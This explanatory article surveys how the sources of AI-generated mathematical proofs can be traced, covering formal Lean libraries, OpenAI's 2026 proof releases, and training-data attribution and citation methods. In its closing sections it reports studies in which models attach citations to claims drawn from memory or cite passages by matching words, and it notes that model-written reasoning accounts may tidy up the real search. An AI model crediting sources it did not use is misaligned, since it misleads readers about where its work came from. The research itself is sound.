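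A later theorem that applies the copy has `aux_17` among its dependencies and no link to `rivera_square`. If the theorem's author writes the steps directly into the main proof instead, there is no lemma name to follow. The dependency list is accurate in both cases, because the new theorem does not need Rivera's version once somebody has proved the lemma again.

A program could catch this copy by comparing proof terms while ignoring names. This check would be easy to evade, for example by stating the result as 2 * (n * j) and adding a step that swaps the factors. For a lemma this short, a match would also be weak evidence of copying.

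Identifier names affect a language model's search for a proof much more than they affect the kernel's check. Lixing Li renamed the identifiers throughout the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises in basic arithmetic, and tested state-of-the-art models on the renamed version. All of them took longer than with the familiar names. The models apparently use learned associations with those names when they search for a proof, although renaming does not change the logical content.

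### What guided the search

A language model that works with Lean typically sketches an argument, searches the library for useful results, writes code and revises it when Lean returns an error. The finished file contains the last version but omits the prompt, the failed attempts, the search results and the training that made the model try one idea before another.

The next proof shows how little may remain. It establishes that the equation x² = 61y² + 1 has a solution in which y is greater than zero:

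```
example : ∃ x y : Nat, 0 < y ∧ x * x = 61 * (y * y) + 1 :=
  ⟨1766319049, 226153980, by decide⟩
```

Suppose a Lean file proves that x² − 61y² = 1 has a solution in positive integers by giving x = 1766319049 and y = 226153980. Lean only has to multiply the numbers out. The Indian mathematician Bhāskara II found this solution in the 12th century, and Pierre de Fermat set the equation as a challenge in 1657. Whoever wrote the file could have taken the numbers from a history of mathematics or computed them by a standard method that uses continued fractions. A language model could also have reproduced them from its training data. The file would be the same in each case, so checking it can't show where the numbers came from.

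Learned lemma selection also obscures a proof's origins, on a larger scale. In the Mizar experiment by Alama and colleagues, a program that had learned from earlier proofs picked Vampire's premises, but Vampire's derivations contain no trace of those proofs.

How closely a formal proof reflects the original search also depends on when it was written. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), AxiomProver, a tool from the company Axiom, translates a problem into Lean and develops the proof there, and human mathematicians add an academic explanation afterwards. Its Lean file is therefore a direct product of the search. When a model finds an argument in ordinary prose and formalizes it later, the Lean version is a translation, and it may depart from the original argument where the library makes a different route easier.

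### Lemma names and credit in formal libraries

Mathlib usually names a theorem after what it states. Fermat's little theorem states that if a prime p does not divide a number a, then a to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. One Mathlib version is called `ZMod.pow_card_sub_one_eq_one`, after the formula rather than a person. A comment beside it gives the traditional name, but that name does not identify who first proved the theorem. Fermat stated it in a letter of 1640 without proving it there. Leonhard Euler published the first proof in the 18th century, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had left much the same proof in an unpublished manuscript.

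A Mathlib file opens with a copyright notice and a list of the people who wrote the formal version. A description of the contents often follows, with references to books and papers. The project's version history records the date of every change. Some theorems also have a tag that points to the matching entry in the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry.

With this information in place, named dependencies can preserve credit in later work. If later authors apply `rivera_square` instead of copying it, anybody can trace their theorem to the lemma, the lemma to its file, and the file to the people who formalized it and to the 1968 paper. People have to maintain these records, because every proof in the file still passes the kernel if somebody deletes the reference. An automated check can require a file to have a list of authors, but it cannot verify that the list is right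 or that the reference is to the earliest source.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) treats this upkeep as skilled work. It recommends that subject experts guide how reusable formal libraries are built and maintained, and that universities count formalization and the maintenance of open projects in hiring and promotion. It also proposes that new expositions cite earlier ones, and that papers merely using a result cite whatever will be "most helpful to the reader". This rule would make references less informative about origins, because the cited source need not be the first publication or the text the author learned from. A library that adopted the rule would have to record those separately.

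### The records that came with OpenAI's releases

OpenAI published two large sets of machine-generated proofs in 2026. The first, on 1 August, consisted of ten results from an internal version of its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the arguments, people then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and the model formalized each argument in Lean "afterward". The second release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

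Their accompanying records differ considerably. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the October figures for certificates and prompts. The software developer Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the August records lacked the prompts and the number of failed attempts.

| Record | August: 10 results | October: 372 results |
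|---|---|---|
| Complete Lean certificates | All 10 | 42 percent |
| Prompts | None | 10 results |
| Account of the model's reasoning | Model-written account for each | Compressed summaries for the same 10 |
| Number of problems attempted | Not given | About 4,000 |

A Lean certificate proves that the formal statement follows from the axioms. noze found no added axioms in the ten main August files, and no `sorry`, the word that marks an unproved gap in Lean. Quartz (2026) gives a `sorry` count of zero for the whole repository, but noze found the word in a separate folder of challenge statements for Comparator, a tool for rechecking the proofs. Those gaps do not affect the proofs. Because the certificates came after the arguments, they are evidence that the arguments work but contain no information about how the model found them.

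In *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), the French news site Actu Alt Plus reports that 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22 percent, had their main result checked in Lean as of October. Leech and colleagues give a much higher share, 42 percent of 372 problems, but that is about 156 problems, so the two figures may describe nearly the same certificates. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI refers to formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promises more. The rest had no such guarantee when they were released. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, the computer scientist Fortnow (2026) quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs.

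A correct proof of the wrong statement is useless, so somebody has to compare the formal version with the original problem. The August repository makes this easier with a file called `formalization.yaml`. According to noze, the file lists twelve main results, with the Lean name, location and axioms of each, so that a reader can check the translation without reading the 249-page manuscript. It gives the review status as "agent-reviewed". The axioms are the three standard ones that Mathlib rests on, which rules out hidden assumptions but does not show where an idea came from.

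For October, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is harder to confirm for some statements than for others. One manuscript proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of the primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error. Their account of the proof's ideas comes from the manuscript's prose, which presents the contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. A reader could not learn this from the certificate.

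According to noze, the August metadata also credits two earlier Lean projects on sphere packing on which the formalization builds, and includes a note that OpenAI had contacted their authors. This is direct evidence of where some of the formal code came from, but not of where the model got its argument. The manuscript's chapter on Connes's rigidity conjecture mentions an independent counterexample by Shuoxing Zhou, which he had developed partly with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. People added both notes, and neither prevented complaints about missing citations elsewhere in the release.

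A week before the October release, an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which asks companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that first introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. These citations show which papers introduced an idea first, but they don't show whether the model got the idea from those papers. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* also asks for copyright headers and a `formalization.yaml` with each formal proof. OpenAI said that it had used the recommendations and committed to improving the citations in future releases.

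**Accounts of the reasoning.** OpenAI describes the August accounts as the model's narration of its thinking process. Willison says the model used unpublished reasoning traces to reconstruct how it found each proof. These accounts have no bearing on correctness, which the certificate already covers. They are some evidence of origin, because they may report which approaches the model tried and where the decisive idea appeared. But readers cannot compare them with the traces, and a model describing its own search may make a series of guesses look more orderly than it was.

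Leech and colleagues object that the repository calls the ten October summaries "reasoning traces" when they are compressed versions of the traces. Even the full traces, like Aletheia's logs, would omit the model's training, so a lemma the model had learned from a paper could appear in them as an idea with no source.

A prompt is good evidence of what the user contributed. One of Axiom Math's repositories includes the instruction its system received, so readers can see that it was told to read a file containing a conjecture and formalize it, with no method suggested. The advisory group asked for the prompts behind every released result, together with the model's name, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. OpenAI published prompts for fewer than 3 percent of its October results. The average computing effort was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but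 the effort spent on any individual proof can't be determined from that average.

For the other 362 results, readers cannot tell whether the prompt contained only the problem or also pointed the model to a method or paper. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) adds that outside researchers have no access to the model, so they cannot test whether it finds the same argument when given only the problem.

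## How language models lose their sources, and attempts to trace them in training data

A language model keeps no record of the documents behind its output, so researchers have tried to trace them in other ways. They have estimated how much a document influenced an output, searched the training data for text that matches the output, and tested whether a particular document was in the data. They have also trained models to name their sources.

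### How training mixes documents together

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step of training, a program takes a small batch of texts and adjusts the weights, which are the model's numerical parameters:

```
θ_new = θ_old − (η/n) · [ ∇L(x₁, θ_old) + … + ∇L(xₙ, θ_old) ]
```

Here θ stands for all the weights together, and x₁ to xₙ are the n texts in the batch. L(x, θ) is the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual tokens of text x a low probability. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased, so subtracting the gradient lowers the loss. The learning rate η is small and limits the size of the step. Developers use more elaborate versions of this rule, but these also combine many texts in each update.

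Language models lose their sources because training adds together the changes that different texts make to each weight. Suppose one text in a batch raises a weight by 0.003 and another lowers it by 0.001. The weight moves from 0.410 to 0.412, and nobody can work out the two contributions from the new value. Later batches change the same weight again, by amounts that depend on all the earlier changes. A developer can keep a log of which texts were in which batch, but that log would list the whole training set without showing which texts mattered for a given output.

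To generate an answer, the program repeats a single operation:

```
yᵢ ~ p( · | q, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ ; θ)
```

The prompt is q, and yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. The function p gives a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt, the answer so far and the weights θ. The sign ~ means that the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the answer and draws the next one. The training texts affect the answer only through θ.

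If a model searches the web while it works, the pages it finds become part of q, and a log can record them. Mossel cautions that even then, the link between the retrieved pages and the claims in the answer is imperfect. Without a search, a request for references just makes the model generate more tokens in the same way. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 questions based on scientific papers, along with three example answers with citations. Its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but its citation score was zero. A citation counted only if it named the paper the question came from.

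### Copies, paraphrases and combinations

Models can nevertheless reproduce some texts word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measures how likely a model is to continue a passage from a book with exactly the next 50 tokens, across 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The results vary widely. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had memorised most of several books and all of a few. Smaller models had generally memorised less.

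A verbatim match does not always identify the source. Some models could reproduce particular passages from a book but little else of it, possibly because other texts in their training data quoted those passages.

Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts continuations that differ from the original by a few edits. For one passage, the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a version within five edits was 0.863.

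Mossel lists three further possibilities for a passage that is not a copy. It may paraphrase a single source, combine a few, or be a genuine synthesis, and the user has no reliable way to tell which. Mathematics makes this harder because an argument can keep its idea while all its words and symbols change. Take the fact that, at any party, the number of people who shake an odd number of hands is even. The key step of the proof could appear in either of these forms:

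```
Original:   Each handshake involves two people, so adding up
            everyone's handshakes gives twice the number of
            handshakes.

Restated:   A is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so its
            entries sum to twice the total above the diagonal.
```

In the restated version, A is a table with a row and a column for each guest, and an entry is 1 if the two guests shook hands and 0 otherwise. Both versions count every handshake twice, once for each guest, so the total is even. This is possible only if an even number of guests shook an odd number of hands. The longest run of words the two versions share is "twice the".

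Detection becomes less reliable as the wording differs more from the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier detector of plagiarism in ordinary prose that was 100 percent accurate for verbatim copies, 88 percent for paraphrases and 62 percent for reused ideas.

### Influence functions

The most direct way to find out whether a document mattered would be to remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare the results. This is far too expensive for a large model and millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. This makes them a form of training-data attribution, which means estimating which training documents influenced a given output. The user supplies the weights, an output and a set of training documents, and gets a score for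 each document x:

```
I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x, θ)
```

The function f(θ) is the quantity the user wants to explain, usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the output. Its gradient, ∇f(θ), lists how fast f changes with each weight. ∇L(x, θ) is the gradient of the loss on document x, as in the training formula. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient of the total training loss changes with the weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a single document's gradient into an estimated shift of all the weights. The superscript ᵀ means that the two lists on either side are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added up. A positive score means that counting the document slightly more heavily in training would have made the output more likely.

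A model with one parameter, θ, shows how the estimate works. Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 5. Let f be θ itself, so that ∇f is 1. H is also 1, and the gradient of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the influence of 9 is 4. Removing 9 lowers its weight in the average from 1/3 to 0, which gives an estimate of 5 − 4/3, or about 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. The estimate gets the direction right but understates the change, because the formula is accurate only for very small changes in a data point's weight.

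For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 billion billion entries. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from much smaller tables. They also left out the weights of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. Most of the computation then goes into calculating the gradient for each document. Scoring the whole training set for a single output would take about as much computation as training the model, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens.

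Ruis and colleagues tested two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. They found answers to only two of the smaller model's mathematical questions and none of the larger model's, although the sample of training data did include answers to some of the steps.

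The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the same calculation with other numbers. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for finding a slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a general procedure learned from many documents rather than retrieving stored answers.

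If research proofs work the same way, the causal origin of a lemma may be hundreds of texts that use a similar technique, none much more influential than the rest. The handshake argument would draw on many examples of counting the same thing in two ways, and the paper that published it first might rank low in influence. But a lemma that occurs in only one paper could behave more like an obscure fact. The experiment did not test this, since its questions were at school level. Ruis and colleagues also concede that the models may have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though they consider this unlikely.

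The formula can in principle identify a source even when the notation has changed, because it compares effects on the weights rather than wording. Some of the influential documents for factual questions contained the answer in Spanish or Portuguese. In practice, the scores also pick up superficial similarities. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. The scores partly reflected common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. A mathematics paper could likewise score highly for a proof because it uses the same stock phrases.

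Attribution methods also disagree about which training documents matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-comparison models, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well on document scores, but agreement between these groups was low. Two investigators using different methods could therefore trace the same lemma to different papers even if neither made a mistake.

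Newer methods reverse the calculation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a model slightly towards a generated text and slightly away from it, then measures how the loss on each training sample changes. The method outperforms earlier ones on measures of influence, but the paper still describes the underlying task as an open problem.

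### Exact text matching

Searching for shared wording takes much less computation, so it can cover a whole training set. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds training documents that contain verbatim parts of a model's answer. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The main part of the search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

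The speed comes from sorting the training text in advance. The system treats every position in the text as the start of a phrase and arranges these phrases alphabetically. If the entire training text were "twice the sum of the row", the index would be:

```
of the row
row
sum of the row
the row
                 <-- "the sum above the diagonal" belongs here
the sum of the row
twice the sum of the row
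```

To look up "the sum above the diagonal", the program finds where it belongs in the list and compares it with its two neighbours. The longest match must be with one of them, and here it is "the sum". One lookup for each position in the answer therefore finds all the longest matches.

OLMoTrace then keeps the matches made up of the most unusual words, about 23 for a typical answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each match. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary fits the question and answer as a whole. When GPT-4o rated the relevance of the results from 0 to 3, the top document scored 1.82 on average.

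In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model correctly solved a counting problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one line of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the training data. That match locates a routine calculation but not the idea for solving the problem. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. The system would also miss the restated handshake argument, because "twice the" occurs in many unrelated texts.

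### Tracing renamed code

Formal proofs are code, so methods for tracing code are relevant to them. Gurioli and colleagues built HybridSourceTracker, a tracing system that tolerates renamed variables. A model with 300 million parameters first converts each piece of code into a list of numbers, so that similar pieces get similar lists, and a database returns the 100 pieces closest to the query. The system then compares short character sequences from each of these with those in the query, using a long-established method for detecting plagiarized code. Renaming a variable changes some of these sequences but not the rest.

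They took 10 million pieces of code from a public training set, used most of them for training and tested the system on collections of up to 100,000. The score in the table is the average of 1 divided by the true source's rank, as a percentage, so it is 100 if the source always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
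| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did better on very short fragments, which seldom contain a renamed variable. In longer fragments, each new name breaks up a match, and the remaining pieces appear in many files. A similar system trained on Lean code might well connect `aux_17`, the renamed lemma from the earlier example, to `rivera_square`, but this is uncertain because the lemma is so short.

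These scores measure how well the systems find a known source. Gurioli and colleagues cut the fragments out of the collection themselves, so they knew where each one came from, but a fragment written by a language model might resemble a file in the collection without having come from it. Gurioli and colleagues also left out code that does the same thing in a different way, because such code may generalise over many sources and so have no unique origin. The restated handshake argument is the mathematical equivalent of such code.

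### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It relies on the tendency of models to predict texts they were trained on slightly better than comparable new ones. The difficulty is that some texts are easy to predict anyway. The strongest tests deal with this by training many additional models, called reference models, some with the text and some without it. One such test, LiRA, then calculates a ratio:

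```
Λ(x) = p(ℓ | x in the training data) / p(ℓ | x not in the training data)
```

Here ℓ is the loss of the model under investigation on text x. The distribution of the loss in each case is estimated from the reference models, and p is the likelihood of ℓ under that distribution. A ratio above 1 suggests that the text was in the training data.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. They measured an attack's success by the probability that the attack gives a random training text a higher score than a random text from outside the training data, which would be 0.5 for guessing. For models trained in a single pass, on an amount of data suited to their size, this probability ranged from 0.547 to 0.699.

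The results are weak partly because a single document seen once among millions has little effect on the weights. Repetition makes detection easier. For a model with 140 million parameters, the detection score rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. The judgment of whether an individual text was in the training data could also change with the order in which the model processed that data.

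Few people could afford to train even one reference model at the scale of current commercial systems. Tests that don't use reference models often perform no better than guessing. Some earlier work reported success of about 0.8 on large models, but its examples of text from outside the training data were all written after the model's training cutoff. Hayes and colleagues explain that this made the figures unreliable, because newer texts differ from older ones in ways unrelated to whether the model was trained on them. Their own models are far smaller than today's commercial ones. Detection got easier with larger models when the amount of training data stayed the same, but showed no steady trend when the data grew in proportion to model size.

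For a disputed proof, the test would take the suspected source as its input, so the wording of the machine's version would not matter. But someone would already have to suspect a particular source. As with a near-duplicate found in the training data, a positive result would not show that the model had used the paper. Nor does a text's presence in the data mean that the model can readily reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues estimate that even the most easily reproduced of these would take about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90 percent probability.

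### Training models to name their documents

Source-aware training gives the model something to cite by attaching an identifier to each document. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, introduced it in a small experiment. They invented 100,000 documents with facts about fictitious people and trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the documents and their identifiers. They then trained it to answer questions and give the matching identifier, choosing the weights that maximise

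```
Σ [ log P(r | z; θ) + log P(c | r, z; θ) ]
```

Here z is a question, r the correct response and c the identifier of a document that supports r. P is the probability that the model assigns, and Σ sums over all the training examples. The first term rewards correct answers and the second correct citations. For documents that were not in the citation exercises, the model's first choice of identifier was right for 47.3 percent of its correct answers. The most successful version repeated the identifier after every sentence, which made the training text about 80 percent longer.

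The second term also shows a limitation, because the model chooses c after producing r and so learns to match a finished answer with a document. This is close to post-hoc attribution, except that the model draws on its weights instead of a search engine. In the experiment, each fact came from only one document, so a document that supported the answer was also its source. A mathematical technique, however, may appear in hundreds of papers, and the model could learn to cite one that supports a step but had little effect on how it found that step.

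The method did not carry over easily to real documents. Huang and colleagues used a corpus of 390 million tokens that included Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, with document titles as identifiers. When they simply added the titles to the text, a 7-billion-parameter model was correct in only 2.4 percent of its citations for questions about scientific papers. The model often learned to connect a title with exact wording, but rarely with a fact expressed in other words.

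Generating exercises that restate the facts in different ways gave better results. Some exercises give a title and ask about the content, while others give the content and require the model to cite titles. With both kinds, citation precision on the same questions rose to 32.6 percent for the larger model and 20.0 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters. The exercises added 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original corpus. In a separate test on invented documents, the larger model identified 95.2 percent of the documents from their full text but only 54.2 percent from its own answers to questions about them.

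Because these exercises teach the model to recognise restated content, this approach might connect the two handshake arguments, but nobody has shown that it works for proof ideas. The tests cover facts and short explanations, where it is much clearer what counts as a supporting document. The corpus is also about 12,000 times smaller than the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) comes closer to faithful citation, but only for information supplied by the user or in documents given to the model. It trains models to end each answer with a line naming the information they relied on, and it determines the correct labels by intervention, so that they reflect what the answer depended on. If the model answers from its own knowledge, the correct entry is "none", so a lemma learned in training would go uncredited even if the model followed its instructions perfectly.

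### Who has the necessary access

All of these methods need some access to the training data or the model, but they differ in how much:

| Method | Access to the model | Access to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Full weights | Every document to be scored |
| Text and code matching | Only the output | The whole training set, indexed for searching |
| Membership inference with reference models | The loss on the suspected text | The suspected text and enough similar data to train the reference models |
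| Source-aware training | Permission to train the model further | Documents with identifiers |

Outsiders can meet these requirements for a few open models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and Mossel notes that IBM does the same for its Granite family. Most of the methods need more than public weights. Anyone can test whether a Llama model reproduces a book, but finding all the training documents that contain a given lemma would require the full training set. Several members of Ruis and colleagues' team worked at Cohere, whose training data is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the ranking of the larger model's documents even though its weights are public.

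For closed models such as those behind OpenAI's mathematical results, only the developer has both the weights and the training data. Before publishing a new proof, the developer could search that data for matching wording. Outsiders could do the same if the developer offered a searchable index, which Gurioli and colleagues regard as the minimum for responsible deployment.

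## Finding sources after the proof is written

A reader who cannot search a model's training data can still search the published literature for work that matches the model's proof. This is called post-hoc attribution, and it requires only the finished text and a search tool. It can find a source that supports a step, or an earlier publication that has priority, but it does not show whether either one led the model to the step.

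### From claims to citations

Suppose a model has written a short proof that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime p greater than 3. A program that adds sources to the proof would typically work as follows:

1. Split the proof into claims. One of them is that the product of two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 8.
2. Turn each claim into a query, such as "Is the product of consecutive even numbers divisible by 8?"
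3. Retrieve web pages or papers and pick out the most relevant passages.
4. Test whether a passage supports the claim, usually with a second model that judges whether one text implies another.
5. Attach a citation if it does. If the passage contradicts the claim, revise the claim.

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind. It combines the first two steps by having a language model write questions that cover everything in the text. For each question, the system retrieves five web pages through Google, cuts them into four-sentence snippets and keeps the most relevant snippet. The language model then compares the answer in the snippet with the answer in the text. In one example, people switch nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep according to the text, but about every two hours according to an article. The system changes only the number. At the end it lists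 up to five snippets as evidence.

Human judges checked what share of sentences the evidence fully supported. For factual answers written by Google's PaLM model, the share rose from 35.4 percent before the edits to 43.4 percent after. For chains of reasoning, it rose from 24.5 to 31.5 percent.

When RARR corrected a step in an argument, it did not update the steps that depended on it. One passage it edited contained the argument that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion. In a proof, the same kind of edit could leave a corrected lemma that no longer implies the theorem.

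The wording of a query also affects which sources turn up. Gao and colleagues searched for the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches" and found an article that agreed about California. When they searched for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article that named South Carolina. Queries copied from a machine's proof could favour sources that share its wording over the paper that introduced the idea.

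### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually score citations with two measures. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines citation recall as the percentage of sentences that follow from the passages they cite. Citation precision is the percentage of citations that help to support their sentence. Counting claims instead of sentences, the proof about primes might look like this after a program has added four sources:

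| Claim | Source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1) | none | |
| 2. p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so their product is a multiple of 8 | A | yes |
| 3. p is not a multiple of 3, so p − 1 or p + 1 is | B | yes |
| 4. A multiple of both 8 and 3 is a multiple of 24 | C | yes |
| 5. Therefore p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 | D | no, D is about p² + 2 |

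```
citation recall     = supported claims / all claims         = 3/5 = 60%
citation precision  = supporting citations / all citations  = 3/4 = 75%
```

Deleting sources B, C and D would raise precision to 100 percent but lower recall to 20 percent, so neither number means much alone. Many benchmarks combine them in their harmonic mean, which is 67 percent for the full list.

Recall is an awkward measure for proofs because it penalises claims that need no source. Claim 1 is school algebra and claim 5 follows from the others, yet both count as failures. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also penalises self-evident sentences. In a proof of a new theorem, the final claim should have no supporting source, because a paper stating it would show that the theorem was already known.

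Programs usually score citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), which introduced the widely used ALCE benchmark, compares its automatic scores with human judgments. The two agreed in 85.1 percent of cases for citation recall and 77.6 percent for citation precision. The scoring model could not recognise partial support, so it rejected some useful citations. Partial support is common in mathematics, where an earlier paper may prove a lemma only under an extra assumption.

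### Searching before, during or after writing

Many systems search before writing and add the passages they find to the model's prompt. Others let the model decide when to search as it writes. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) finds that, among approaches that rely on external documents, 58 percent search before writing and 18 percent search afterwards.

Whether a program searches for sources before or after the model writes the text matters for causal origin, because a passage found afterwards can have influenced the text only through the model's training, which the search does not examine.

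In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared methods that cite while writing with methods that add citations to a finished draft. They tested four methods of each kind, nearly all with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on four datasets. The table gives the results for the most elaborate method of each kind. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but recall here is the share of a fixed list of correct citations that the method recovered.

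| Dataset | Citing while writing | Citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE, general questions | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite, long documents | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS, scientific papers | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER, checking of facts | 94% | 77% |

Two university library staff also rated 100 responses for each method and dataset. They found every claim properly supported in 78 percent of the responses with citations added after writing and 69 percent of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses and citing while writing where precision matters most.

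The evidence for that recommendation is mixed. On the dataset of scientific papers, which is the closest to mathematics, the two approaches did equally poorly. Saxena and colleagues also conclude that searching is the main source of good citations, but on ALCE, citing afterwards scored 88 percent with a simple prompt and no search, and adding a search lowered the score to 34 percent. More importantly for provenance, all of these scores measure whether the text agrees with a source, not whether the source influenced it.

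### Citations that support a claim without being its source

Suppose the model learned the argument in claim 2 from lecture notes in its training data, and a later search found textbook A, which makes the same point. The citation to A is correct, and recall and precision remain 60 and 75 percent, but the model did not use A to write the proof.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the model was given the document, and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. The paper uses "post-rationalization" to mean producing an answer from memory and then looking for a document that fits. By its definition of faithfulness, citations that a program adds afterwards in a separate step are always unfaithful, even when they are correct.

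Their experiment tested Cohere's Command R+, which has a better chance of citing faithfully because it receives the retrieved passages before it writes. They let the model answer questions from five Wikipedia passages, then copied a few words of the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that did not support it, and ran the model again. If the model now cited that passage, it was probably matching words. The model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

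Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the copied words. The control made little difference for random passages and none for relevant, uncited ones. But a passage the model has already cited elsewhere in its answer will be cited with or without the copied words, so a simple count for these passages is meaningless. Wallat and colleagues' 55 percent comes from such passages and may largely consist of citations the model would have made anyway.

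Khan and Bhuyan found that, for relevant, uncited passages, the model followed the copied words for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 percent on one based on web pages. These rates are far below 57 percent, but the model was different and the count was stricter because it included only citations attached to the matching sentence. They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, although the test could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points. A model rewarded only for correct proofs may not learn to credit its sources either.

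In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. An answer with the false value came from the passages, and one with the original value came from the model's memory. Across six models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of classifiable claims came from memory. In the four largest models, at least 89 percent of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

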